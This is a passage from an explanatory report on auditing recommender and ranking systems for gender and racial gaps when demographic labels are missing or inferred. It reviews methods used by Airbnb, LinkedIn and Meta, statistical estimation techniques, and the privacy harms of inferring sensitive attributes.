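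Among the equestrians, the "fair" re-ranking disadvantaged Hispanic men, who had not been disadvantaged in the original ranking. An average fairness score can easily miss this, because the equestrian list as a whole became fairer. Among the founders, labelling errors could also push a group too high. One algorithm mislabelled three high-scoring Black men, so DetConstSort moved two low-scoring Black men to very high positions to make up for the apparent absence of high-scoring Black men.

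Some of these results depend on a few people, so a different list could change who gains and who loses, which is part of the problem with using the method. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson advise against using inferred labels in a fair ranking algorithm unless the labels are extremely accurate. Overall ranking quality hardly changed whether or not the re-ranking achieved fairness, so checking it would not reveal a failure.

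### Later work on wrong labels in rankings

*Fair Ranking Under Uncertainty* (Tessier, Vadlamudi and Venkataraman, 2023), a follow-up by three undergraduates, found the opposite. It ranked professional basketball players and the runners in two road races, using three services to infer gender from names. Less accurate labels led to fairer rankings, both with DetConstSort and with DELTR, which builds fairness into the training of the ranking model.

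They call this unexpected and suggest they may have tuned DELTR poorly, but poor tuning of DELTR wouldn't readily explain why DetConstSort showed the same pattern. An earlier student project they cite found that less accurate labels made DELTR's rankings less fair, as one would expect. The follow-up is a reason to test re-ranking on each dataset, but it is only weak support for choosing less accurate labels.

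Other researchers have tried to design rankings that tolerate labelling errors. Mehrotra and Vishnoi, in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, assume that these errors occur randomly and independently across people. Labels inferred from a behaviour log probably violate this assumption, since a model makes more mistakes about light users than heavy ones. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) avoids labels by adding randomness to the order, and reports better results than DetConstSort.

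Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson point out that a method designed for uncertain labels can be fair only on average over many rankings. They think this may be acceptable for online dating but not for hiring. A candidate who loses an interview because of a wrong label isn't helped if the errors balance out over later vacancies.

### How Airbnb and LinkedIn measure racial gaps

Airbnb, LinkedIn and Meta have all published methods for estimating race in the United States, and none of these methods relies on purchases or clicks to assign a racial label:

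| Company | What it estimates | From what | What it does with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | The race other people perceive | First name and profile photo | Measures gaps in booking success |
| LinkedIn | Race and ethnicity | Surname and location, plus a small survey | Measures gaps between groups |
| Meta | Race and ethnicity | Surname and postcode | Measures the audience of an ad and adjusts its delivery |

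Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts turned away guests because of their race. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, explain that hosts react to the race they perceive, so the company needs to measure perceived race. People at an outside firm look at each guest's first name and photo and record the race they perceive. Airbnb had considered BISG, but preliminary internal research suggested that it wasn't accurate enough to measure the gap in acceptance rates precisely.

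The system makes it hard for anyone at Airbnb to look up a particular guest's label. Before sending out the names and photos, Airbnb groups guests with similar booking records and gives everyone in a group the same figures. For example, if two guests each had one request accepted, but one guest had one rejection and the other had two, both records would show 1.5 rejections.

In the version that Basu and colleagues favour, at least five guests share each record. If all the guests who share a record have the same perceived race, the system randomly changes one guest's label. Airbnb then deletes the codes that connect labels to records, so its analysts can compare groups without knowing who is in them.

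This protection makes the measurements slightly less accurate. Basu and colleagues simulated experiments with 400,000 booking requests in which a new feature narrowed the gap in acceptance rates by one percentage point. The average estimate of the improvement was 3.4% too small with at least five guests per record and 11.3% too small with at least 100. The simulation assigned people to groups at random, so these figures measure only the effect of anonymisation, not how often two observers would disagree about the same photo.

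According to Fortune (2022), Airbnb's first results came from a random sample of 750,000 booking requests. In 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that these rates were 94.8% and 96.2% in 2023, nearly halving the gap from 2.7 to 1.4 points.

The improvement looks smaller when failure rates are compared in relative terms. Guests perceived as Black failed to book 46% more often than guests perceived as white in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%), and 37% more often in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%). Failures became less common for everyone, which by itself would narrow the percentage-point gap. Both comparisons are correct, but publishing only the percentage-point gap makes a company's progress sound greater.

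Airbnb changed its service without treating guests differently by race. Its analysis had found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, and guests with reviews are more likely to get a booking. The company therefore made it easier for anyone travelling on a friend's booking to receive a review. It also relaxed a rule that had kept some guests from booking instantly, without a host's approval. Airbnb says it won't use perceived race to change any individual's experience. The success rates can't show how much these changes helped, because other things changed at the same time.

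*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation (PPRE) system, which combines BISG probabilities with answers from a relatively small number of members who reported their own race. The system uses secure two-party computation, which lets two computers calculate a result together without sharing their data. It also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to the totals so that they reveal very little about any one person. LinkedIn has applied the system to the candidates who appear in its results and to the people who view them.

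*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) sets out the rules for this system. LinkedIn won't assign a single race to any member or save its estimates, and members can opt out. The survey answers are particularly useful because an auditor can check the BISG estimates against them. But opt-outs could distort the results, just as survey refusals can.

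### How Meta adjusts the delivery of ads

Meta goes further than measurement. Under a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice, it built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads, and later extended it to job and credit ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. The system compares a group's share of an ad's views with its share of all the ad views that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days:

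variance = ½ × Σ | share of eligible audience's views − share of this ad's views |

The variance is half the sum, over all groups, of the absolute difference between a group's share of the eligible audience's views and its share of the ad's views. If women and men each account for half of the eligible audience's views, but women account for 60% of the ad's views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta uses the gender that people report and estimates race with BISG. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires the variance to be 10% or less for gender in 91.7% of ads and for estimated race in 81% of ads.

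When the variance is too high, VRS raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. The component that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not anyone's race or gender. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid would bring the audience closer to the target. Meta therefore uses inferred race only in totals, but those totals influence which individuals see the ad.

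Wrong labels could make an ad appear to meet the target when it doesn't. Suppose the labels correctly identify 70% of Black users and wrongly mark 10% of everyone else as Black, and that these rates are the same for people who see the ad and people who don't. If Black users' share of the ad's views is 15 points too low, the measured shortfall will be only (0.7 − 0.1) × 15 = 9 points, so the ad would pass the 10% limit in a comparison of Black users with everyone else.

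Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that an outside consulting firm, Guidehouse, verified Meta's compliance. Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied and got the same coverage figures. This confirmed the arithmetic, but Guidehouse had no access to the underlying records, so it couldn't check whether the racial totals were right.

Meeting the target also doesn't mean more people see the ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads with and without VRS. The system reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement's target is also based on views rather than people, so a platform could improve its figures by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users.

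Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) adds that Meta could satisfy the measure by "leveling down", showing the ad less to the better-served group without showing it more to anyone else. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested a different approach that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than VRS.

### What the shop can borrow

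The shop can handle labels much as Airbnb and LinkedIn do. To measure the gap, its analysts need only each customer's recommendation score and predicted probability of being a woman, not names or purchases. Anonymising the scores would be harder for heavy buyers. Basu and colleagues note that active users are more likely to have unusual records, which the system has to alter or remove. If recommendation quality also depends on activity, these changes could distort the measured gap.

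The corrections for label errors carry over less well to the shop. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann assume that a label's error rate is unrelated to how the platform treats someone of a given race. That is unlikely to hold for the shop, because a customer's activity can affect both the predicted label and the recommendations. An audit would therefore need separate error rates for light and heavy buyers.

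Airbnb's reason for measuring perceived race applies only partly to a recommender, which uses purchases rather than the faces and names that hosts see. A gap between users predicted to be women and those predicted to be men could therefore be a real difference in how the system treats people with "female" and "male" shopping habits, even if many of the labels are wrong.

If the shop finds a gap, it should look for a cause it can fix for everyone. Perhaps customers predicted to be women get worse recommendations because they buy more presents, and the recommender treats those presents as evidence of the buyer's own taste. Handling presents better would help anyone who buys them, without making any customer's recommendations depend on a guess about their gender.

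## Auditing without a reliable label for every person

The shop can look for a gap between women and men without guessing every customer's gender. An audit compares averages, so labels for a few thousand customers may be enough. Researchers have also proposed methods that need no real labels, but most of these measure something other than the gap between women and men.

### Asking a sample of customers

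The simplest option is to ask some customers for their gender and compare the recommendation scores of those who answer. The shop already has everyone's score, so the survey needs only one question.

The number of answers limits how small a gap the shop can find. If scores have the same standard deviation s in both groups, the smallest gap that the survey has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

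where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents in each group. Everything after the 2.8 is the standard error of the measured gap. A measured gap must be 1.96 standard errors wide to be significant at the 5% level, and the true gap must be 0.84 wider than that to pass the test four times out of five.

The table uses a standard deviation of 33 points, which Rampisela and colleagues found for one film recommender. The smaller group in the right-hand column makes up 8.3% of respondents, the same share as Black users in the Amazon study.

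| Respondents | Detectable gap, two equal groups | Detectable gap, 8.3% against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.1 points | 23.7 points |
| 500 | 8.3 points | 15.0 points |
| 2,000 | 4.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 20,000 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |

Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many answers. The number needed also depends on the standard deviation, which ranged from 9 to 38 points across the systems and datasets that Rampisela and colleagues tested. The shop can calculate its own standard deviation from the log before it asks anyone a question.

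Many people will decline to answer. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 17% of participants were willing to share their income when shopping online. At that rate, getting 2,000 answers would take almost 12,000 requests. Gender is probably easier to ask about, but race may not be. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) notes that patients are reluctant to reveal their race because they fear discrimination.

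Refusals can distort the gap even if women and men with the same activity level are equally likely to answer. In the earlier example of 500 women and 500 men, most of the women were active, most of the men were inactive, and the true gap was 10 points. Suppose 40% of active customers answer the survey but only 10% of inactive ones do. The respondents are then 170 women with an average score of 0.294 and 80 men with an average of 0.425, so the measured gap is 13 points.

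In this case the shop can correct the averages, because it knows how active every customer is. If it counts each active respondent 2.5 times and each inactive one 10 times, the averages return to 0.28 and 0.38. It can also weight by recommendation score, which it has for every customer. But it can't check whether badly served women refuse the survey more often than badly served men. If they do, the survey will understate the gap, and no weighting based on the log alone will reveal the error.

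An unreliable classifier can still help the shop decide whom to survey. To get more answers from a small group, the shop can send more surveys to customers the classifier assigns to it, then give their answers less weight to make up for the extra invitations. The classifier's mistakes waste some surveys but don't mislabel anyone, because the audit takes group labels from the answers.

### Estimating shares instead of labelling people

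To compare how often women and men get good recommendations, the shop needs to know how many of its well-served customers are women, but not which customers they are. Researchers call estimating such shares quantification, and *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) applies it to fairness audits.

Say a customer is "well served" if at least one hidden purchase appears in their top ten. By Bayes' rule,

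share of women who are well served = (women's share of the well served × share of all customers who are well served) / women's share of all customers

The log gives the share of all customers who are well served. For women's shares, the shop could run a gender classifier and count the labels, which amounts to the thresholded estimator. The basic correction uses the classifier's error rates:

true share = (labelled share − e) / (f − e)

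where f is the fraction of women the classifier correctly labels and e is the fraction of men it wrongly labels as women. The shop can estimate both from a survey, using respondents whom the classifier didn't see in training.

Suppose f is 80% and e is 20%:

| | Well served | Not well served | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Women (unknown to the shop) | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
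| Labelled "woman" | 1,760 | 3,240 | 5,000 |
| Corrected number of women | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 |

Among the well served, 44% have the label "woman", so the estimated share who are women is (0.44 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), which is 40%, or 1,600 people. This means 32% of women and 48% of men are well served, a gap of 16 points. Without the correction, the gap would be 9.6 points. The ad auditors in the previous section used error rates in much the same way.

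The classifier's error rates must be the same for the surveyed customers as for everyone else. They may differ between well-served and badly served customers, so Fabris and colleagues estimate them separately for each outcome. Suppose the classifier correctly classifies 90% of well-served women and men but only 75% of badly served ones, because badly served customers buy less. The estimated gap between women and men would be 17.5 points with a single set of error rates, but the true 16 with separate rates.

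With separate rates, the method can work even if well-served women are more likely to answer the survey than badly served women, which would bias a direct comparison of respondents. The correction assumes only that, at each level of service, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for women who answer as for women who don't, and likewise for men. This is still a strong assumption, as it was for classifiers trained on volunteers.

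A weak classifier also makes the corrected estimate less reliable, because the correction divides by f − e. The illustrative race classifier described earlier found 70% of Black users and wrongly flagged 25% of everyone else, so the divisor is 0.45 and the correction more than doubles any sampling error in the labelled share. If the classifier happened to flag only 20% of a set of customers, the formula would give an estimate that −11% of them were Black.

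In *Measuring Fairness under Unawareness via Quantification*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues tested this correction and several more elaborate ones against the thresholded and weighted estimators. They used records of American adults' incomes, criminal defendants and credit card customers, varied the size and make-up of the data in five ways, and produced more than 700,000 estimates. Quantification methods outperformed the earlier estimators in all five sets of tests. Two of them estimated disparities precisely but classified individuals poorly, which is attractive if the shop doesn't want to hold a list of its customers' probable genders.

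These results are encouraging, but none of the datasets was a behaviour log and every outcome was a yes-or-no decision. The shop could sort customers into bands by their NDCG@10 score and estimate women's share of each band. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) applies quantification to search queries, which is closer to the shop's problem.

### Reporting a range

Sometimes no dataset contains both the outcome and the group. For example, a lender might know who got a loan and where they live, while a census records race and address but not loans. Kallus and colleagues show that combining two such datasets usually isn't enough to determine the gap in outcomes between groups, however large the datasets are.

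The affirmative-action lender from the divided city shows why. The auditor knows how many people from each group applied in each neighbourhood, and how many applicants got a loan, but not which group the successful ones belonged to:

| Neighbourhood | Group a | Group b | Approved | Approved from group a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 70 | 30 | 73 | 43 to 70 |
| Poor | 30 | 70 | 27 | 0 to 27 |

In the rich neighbourhood, at most 30 of the 73 successful applicants can come from group b, so at least 43 come from group a. When the extremes are added up across neighbourhoods, group a's approval rate could be as low as 43%, with group b's at 57%, or as high as 97%, with group b's at 3%. The gap could therefore range from 14 points in favour of group b to 94 points in favour of group a. The true gap of 10 points, the weighted estimate of 18.4 and the thresholded estimate of 46 all fit the data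 equally well.

The range narrows when the proxy predicts the group or the outcome more accurately. If the neighbourhoods were 95% and 5% group a, with the same numbers of approvals, the gap would have to be between 36 and 56 points. The auditor could then be sure that group a was approved at a higher rate, even without knowing any individual's group. For the lender that approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the range is a single value, 40 points, because address fully determines the outcome.

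An auditor can also narrow the range by adding an assumption. If approval rates for neighbours from different groups never differed by more than 10 points, the affirmative-action lender's gap would be between 10 and 27 points. But the data can't confirm that assumption, so the auditor should report the range with and without it.

Kallus and colleagues applied their method to mortgage decisions and to doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and showed how stronger proxies can narrow the ranges. They also added a margin for sampling error, which auditors with small datasets shouldn't leave out.

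The shop could try something similar by combining its own scores with the public Amazon purchase histories, whose owners reported their gender. This would require people with the same purchases to be equally likely to be women in both groups. Fabris and colleagues point out that a company auditing itself has an advantage over an outsider, since it can use all its system's inputs, which are highly informative about the outcome. A survey of the shop's own customers is better still, because it puts each respondent's gender and score in the same dataset.

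### Training against the worst case

Some researchers try to make a recommender fair despite missing labels. Shi and colleagues propose a method that guards against errors in predicted gender:

1. Train a classifier on the users whose gender is known, and predict the gender of the rest.
2. Estimate the classifier's error rate for each gender, using known users held back from training.
3. Consider every way of reweighting the data that differs from the predicted groups by no more than that error rate.
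4. Find the weights that make the gap between groups look worst, adjust the recommender to reduce that gap, and repeat.

The quantity that the training tries to keep low is

prediction error + Σ_s λ_s × |average predicted rating in group s − overall average|

where λ_s sets how much fairness counts for group s. The recommender's settings are chosen to minimise this sum, and the weights to maximise it. For users who refuse to let the system predict their gender, the method assigns a gender at random and allows the widest possible range of errors.

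Shi and colleagues tested it on MovieLens 1M and on Tenrec, a set of video recommendations from the Chinese company Tencent. These are the gaps in average predicted rating between women and men, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Dataset | Users with known gender | No fairness step | Trusting predicted gender | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 10% | 2.25 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| MovieLens | 50% | 2.25 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
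| MovieLens | 90% | 2.25 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Tenrec | 10% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Tenrec | 50% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Tenrec | 90% | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Worst-case training helps most when few labels are available. On the Tenrec dataset, where gender was harder to predict, treating the predicted genders as correct was slightly worse than making no fairness correction until most labels were known. Worst-case training raised prediction error by 1–2%.

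The gap in this table is the difference in predicted ratings between the two gender groups, not in how well the system serves them. In the MovieLens data, 58.7% of the ratings in the smaller gender group were favourable, compared with 56.6% in the larger one. A perfectly accurate system would therefore show a gap of about two points, nearly the same as the untreated recommender's. Closing the gap may be a legitimate aim, but doing so wouldn't show that the shop's recommendations had become equally useful to women and men.

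The researchers also hid labels at random and excluded people with few interactions. They used every test user's true gender to produce the results. A shop that adopted the method without any labels of its own could not tell whether its results matched those on MovieLens or were worse.

### Inference by several personas

*Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (Xin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a recommender without any true demographic labels. A language model invents several personas, such as an anthropologist who looks for cultural cues and a sociologist who thinks about social roles. It guesses each user's gender from their history as each persona in turn, and gives a reason for each guess. The system estimates how often each persona mistakes one gender for the other, and uses the guesses to separate the part of a user's profile that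 reflects gender from the part that reflects other tastes. It makes recommendations from the second part.

The researchers tested the method by training another model to predict gender from the profiles used for recommendations. On MovieLens, the method reduced that model's AUC from 0.72 to 0.60 with one type of recommender and from 0.71 to 0.63 with another. A perfect result would be 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing. The reductions were smaller on Last.fm, from 0.67 to 0.63 and from 0.68 to 0.66. Recommendation quality hardly changed on MovieLens with the first recommender, but NDCG@20 fell by about 10% on Last.fm.

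A majority vote of the personas got gender right for 76% of MovieLens users, only four percentage points better than always guessing "man". On Last.fm, the vote was right for 72% of users, which may be no better than always guessing "man". Still, replacing the guesses with random labels made the results less fair, so the guesses carried some information.

Xin and colleagues also tested clusters of similar users as substitutes for gender labels. The best clusters matched gender for 59% of MovieLens users, compared with 51% for random labels. When several established fairness methods used clusters in place of gender, the profiles stayed as revealing as before or became slightly more so. This is more evidence against treating clusters as demographic groups.

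As with worst-case training, the evaluation relied on true gender labels. These methods may help the shop improve its recommender, but they don't replace an audit.

### Synthetic labels for testing algorithms

A researcher with no demographic data at all can make up labels that follow a chosen pattern. Burke, Kontny and Sonboli (2018), in *Synthetic Attribute Data for Evaluating Consumer-side Fairness*, designed a method called Frequency-Linked Attribute Generation (FLAG) for a dataset from the job site XING, which contains clicks on job advertisements but no usable demographics. FLAG puts a user with j interactions in group B with probability

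β|U| / (j^α × Σ_i S(i)/i^α)

and in group A otherwise. |U| is the number of users and S(i) is the number with i interactions. The researcher chooses β, the share of users who should end up in group B, and α, which controls how much less active that group is. With α at 0, activity makes no difference. With α at 0.23, someone with 20 interactions is 1.7 times as likely to be put in group B as someone with 200.

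With α set to 0.23 and β to 0.34, the synthetic groups resembled the women and men of MovieLens 1M in how many films they had rated. But some combinations of settings are impossible. On the XING data, an α of 1.45 limits group B to 43% of users, because a larger group would require probabilities above 1.

FLAG is useful for testing an algorithm under controlled conditions. The shop could check whether a re-ranking method still works when the less active group is 5% of customers instead of 40%, or whether its audit can find a deliberately planted gap. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues' synthetic labels, described earlier, would be less suitable because they were unrelated to what users did.

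Comparing FLAG's groups can't show how the shop treats women. Burke and colleagues say that FLAG couldn't be used to uncover anyone's demographic status. Women and men on MovieLens prefer different genres, while FLAG's groups differ only in activity and by chance. If the recommender is bad at romantic comedies, comparing groups A and B won't show which gender gets worse recommendations. Any gap between the groups is a weaker version of the gap between light and heavy users, which the shop can measure directly.

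### Measuring inequality between individuals

The shop could also leave groups out and measure how unequally it serves its customers. The Gini coefficient of their scores is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²x̄)

where x_i is customer i's score, n is the number of customers and x̄ is the average score. As explained earlier, the gap between groups can change while G stays the same.

A measure like this might still identify the fairest of several recommenders. Rampisela and colleagues tested this with eight systems (four language models, each with two prompts) on films, jobs and music. They ranked the systems by fairness between demographic groups and by fairness between individuals.

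Two rankings counted as equivalent only if their Kendall's τ was at least 0.9. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With eight systems and no ties, a τ of at least 0.9 means that at most one of the 28 pairs is ordered differently. No individual measure met this standard consistently. The closest match had a τ between 0.64 and 0.79, which means that three to five pairs were ordered differently.

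The Gini coefficient and a similar measure, the Atkinson index, were better at identifying the fairest system. On all three datasets, the system with the least inequality between individuals also had the least inequality between groups. Rampisela and colleagues conclude that an auditor without demographic data can use these measures to estimate which system is fairest.

That conclusion may be too favourable. In each case, the winner also had the highest NDCG@10, or tied for it, so choosing the most accurate system would have worked about as well. Whether they compare groups or individuals, both measures make a system look fairer when its average score is higher. This could explain much of the agreement.

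The standard deviation has the opposite fault. One of the job recommenders ranked as the fairest to individuals on this measure because almost everyone got useless recommendations, so quality varied little between people. Its NDCG@10 was 0.012, the lowest of all the systems. The shop should therefore publish average quality next to any measure of inequality.

### Changing the attribute in a prompt

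If the shop's recommender is a language model, an auditor can write "The user is a woman" in the prompt, record the recommendations, then change "woman" to "man" and compare the results. The purchase history stays the same, so the auditor doesn't need to know the customer's real gender.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, did this with six open-weight language models. They scored the change between two top-ten lists from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common, giving more weight to items near the top. These are the averages across the six models:

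| | Gender changed | Age changed | Race changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Books | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Games | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

When the stated race changed, one model replaced almost its entire film list (0.98), while another barely changed its games list (0.07).

An auditor needs a baseline to interpret such figures, because language models also change their lists when someone merely rewords the request. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, measured the effects of rewording the request and of adding the user's gender, using a model trained to recommend films from MovieLens. They calculated overlap as the number of films on both lists divided by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.75 after rewording and 0.83 after adding gender, so adding gender changed the lists less. The two figures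 come from slightly different versions of the model, but the comparison is a good reason to test harmless changes as well.

The "woman" list and the "man" list may be completely different and equally good, so even a large difference between them doesn't show that women get worse recommendations. Rampisela and colleagues put users' real attributes in the prompt and found that recommendation quality usually changed little. The main exception was one model's music recommendations, whose NDCG@10 fell from 0.31 to 0.21.

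Even if the lists don't change with the stated gender, the recommender may serve women worse than men. Suppose the shop's recommender ignores any statement about gender and gives identical lists in every test. It could still score 0.28 for women and 0.38 for men, because it has learned less about the kinds of products women buy. The test can't detect this gap because it holds the purchase history fixed, and the gap comes from differences in purchase histories. To measure service to real women, an audit has to compare results for women and men who are customers, using their actual purchase histories.

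Goksu and colleagues measured both the accuracy gap between women and men and the overlap between lists with and without a stated gender, using the same users. When the prompt didn't mention gender, the model found the hidden film for 12.5% of users, with a gap of 0.45 percentage points between women and men. After the researchers added facts about films to the training data, the gap fell to 0.10 points, while the overlap stayed at 0.83. This fits the argument that the two measures are separate. But with 1,375 women and 3,620 men, the gap has a standard error of about one point, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the improvement could easily be chance.

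Lu and colleagues also tried to remove the trace of gender from the numbers that models use internally to represent a prompt. In one model, this made the internal difference between the "woman" and "man" prompts almost eight times smaller, but the change in film recommendations rose from 0.36 to 0.76. Perhaps the intervention made the model less stable, but whatever the cause, an engineer who checked only the internal numbers would have concluded that the intervention had worked.

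Prompt tests are most relevant if the shop's system receives such statements in actual use, for example because customers describe themselves in a chat or the shop adds profile details to the prompt. Otherwise, the tests measure responses that no customer will encounter.

### Matching the method to the claim

| Method | Real labels needed | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of a sample | For the respondents | Women get worse recommendations than men by about this much, if weighting has dealt with refusals |
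| Quantification | For a sample, to measure the classifier's errors | About this share of women and this share of men are well served, if the error rates carry over |
| Range from two datasets | In a separate dataset with the same proxies | The gap lies between these two values |
| Worst-case training | For some users, and for a test sample | This way of training reduced the gap in the test sample |
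| Inference by personas | For a test sample | The system's user profiles reveal less about gender than before |
| Synthetic labels (FLAG) | None | This algorithm copes with groups that differ in size and activity in this way |
| Inequality between individuals | None | Quality varies this much from one customer to another |
| Changing the prompt | None | The recommendations change this much when the prompt states a different gender |

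## Privacy harms and the law on inferring group membership

The online shop may have to infer which customers are probably Black or probably have diabetes to find out whether it serves them worse than others. It would then hold a record of customers' likely race or health that they never gave it. A hacker, an advertiser or a government could use that record against the people the auditor wanted to protect. The risk depends on what the shop stores, how long it keeps it and who can see it. These details also largely determine whether the audit is legal.

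### Harms to customers and communities

The record can leak, and removing names is often not enough to protect people. Rocher (2022), in *Misinterpretation, privacy and data protection challenges*, describes how journalists in 2016 obtained the "anonymised" browsing histories of 3 million Germans and identified politicians among them, along with details of their health and sexual preferences. A column headed "probably HIV-positive" would reveal such details more directly than a browsing history, which takes some work to interpret. Fear of exposure also changes what people do. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, cite the dating app Grindr, whose users became far less willing to state their HIV status after learning that the company had shared it with analytics firms. Unlike the shop's customers, those users had chosen to disclose the information in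 the first place.

Misclassification is a separate harm. Rocher points out that a method of guessing gender from first names might be right for 98% of the British population but wrong for all of its non-binary people. Andrus and Villeneuve add that people can feel rejected or invalidated when a system misclassifies them. A customer may never find out about a wrong label if the shop only publishes averages. But if the labels leak, a false prediction of diabetes could do as much damage as a true one, because an insurer who bought the list couldn't tell which predictions were wrong.

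Organisations also find new uses for data they already have. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool trained on demographic data and criminal histories, to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and to guide rehabilitation programmes. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to help choose which prisoners to move to home confinement. As Andrus and Villeneuve note, the data had nothing to do with a pandemic. The shop's customers likewise handed over their purchase records to buy things, so predicting their race is already a use they did not expect, and a fraud team that came across the labels might use them for something else again.

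The most tempting new uses are targeting and pricing. Facebook inferred its users' "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers use it to choose their audience, which caused a public backlash. Insurers have long defended charging some demographic groups more by arguing that each person should pay for their own risk. A shop that predicted its customers' incomes for an audit could use the same predictions to decide who gets a discount. Andrus and Villeneuve also describe how US immigration authorities bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Knowing some people's status helped the authorities track many others, including people who had never shared anything about themselves.

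Finally, a database has to put people into categories that they may dispute. The race someone identifies with can differ from the one they tick on a form and the one strangers see, but a single column can hold only one of these. BISG, which predicts race from surname and address, uses only a handful of census categories and treats Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group. If a service worked badly for one community within that group, the group's average could hide it. Some Indigenous tribes have responded to such problems by collecting their own data and rejecting outsiders' definitions of who belongs, such as the "blood quantum" standard based on ancestry.

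Asking people directly avoids some of these harms, since they know what they have disclosed and can choose the label. Prediction removes that choice. If a customer left the gender field blank on purpose, a shop that predicts their gender overrides that decision.

### The case for having the data anyway

Discrimination can continue even when nobody measures it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but many state and local authorities left it out. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, the missing data largely obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until collection and inference improved. They also argue that ignoring race doesn't make a system fair, because systems that ignore it have often turned out to be as discriminatory as whatever they replaced.

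This argument is strong when the stakes are high and the harm is hard to see from outside, as with medical care, jobs or loans. A patient who gets worse treatment than someone of another race usually has no way to know. The argument is weaker for a shop's product recommendations, where an undetected gap harms people less and a leaked list of predicted illnesses could harm them a great deal. It also doesn't always justify data on every customer. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest small-scale data collection and interviews as other ways to reveal a group's problems.

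Sometimes an auditor doesn't need data about real people. In 2022 the British charity Citizens Advice asked for car insurance quotes using 649 invented customers with different names and postcodes. It found no significant difference in quotes between names within the same postcode area. But quotes were higher in areas where Black or South Asian people made up a large share of the population, and crime, road accidents and deprivation didn't explain the difference. This method only works if the service will deal with invented customers. To test the shop's recommender this way, an auditor would also have to invent realistic purchase histories.

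Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that the extra work of inference gives some protection if data is stolen, since a thief can misuse a list of people's ethnicity more quickly than a list of surnames. This is a reason to prefer holding ordinary data to holding people's answers to sensitive questions. A company that stores its predictions next to customers' names removes that protection, so the predictions add risk even if a thief could have made the same ones from the log.

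### Aggregating, deleting or handing over the data

If the shop keeps only totals, such as the estimated number of women among its well-served customers, a thief can't look anyone up, but comparing totals can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose the shop reports every week how many customers in a small town probably have diabetes. If the number rises from 12 to 13 in a week when one customer joined and nothing else changed, anyone who knows who joined learns that the shop predicts that person has diabetes. Adding random noise to the totals makes this harder, but also makes small gaps harder to measure. Rocher warns that researchers have found ways to attack even systems that add noise, partly because of faulty assumptions and software bugs.

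Deleting the predicted labels limits leaks and later misuse only if the shop also deletes the classifier, or at least lets only the auditors use it. Otherwise, the shop can recreate the labels from its purchase log within minutes. But deletion prevents outsiders from checking the result, and the shop must start again if it wants to know next year whether the gap has narrowed.

A separate auditor could collect the sensitive data and give the shop only the results. *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023) describes one such arrangement, in which customers tell the auditor their demographics and the shop sends its records of how it served them. The Centre, then a British government body, found that 65% of the people it surveyed would be comfortable sharing demographic data with a third party so that organisations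 could check their systems for fairness. They were most comfortable with a consumer rights organisation and least comfortable with a large technology company. But the Centre knew of no British organisation offering this service in 2023, and an auditor working for many companies would hold a larger collection of sensitive data than any of its clients.

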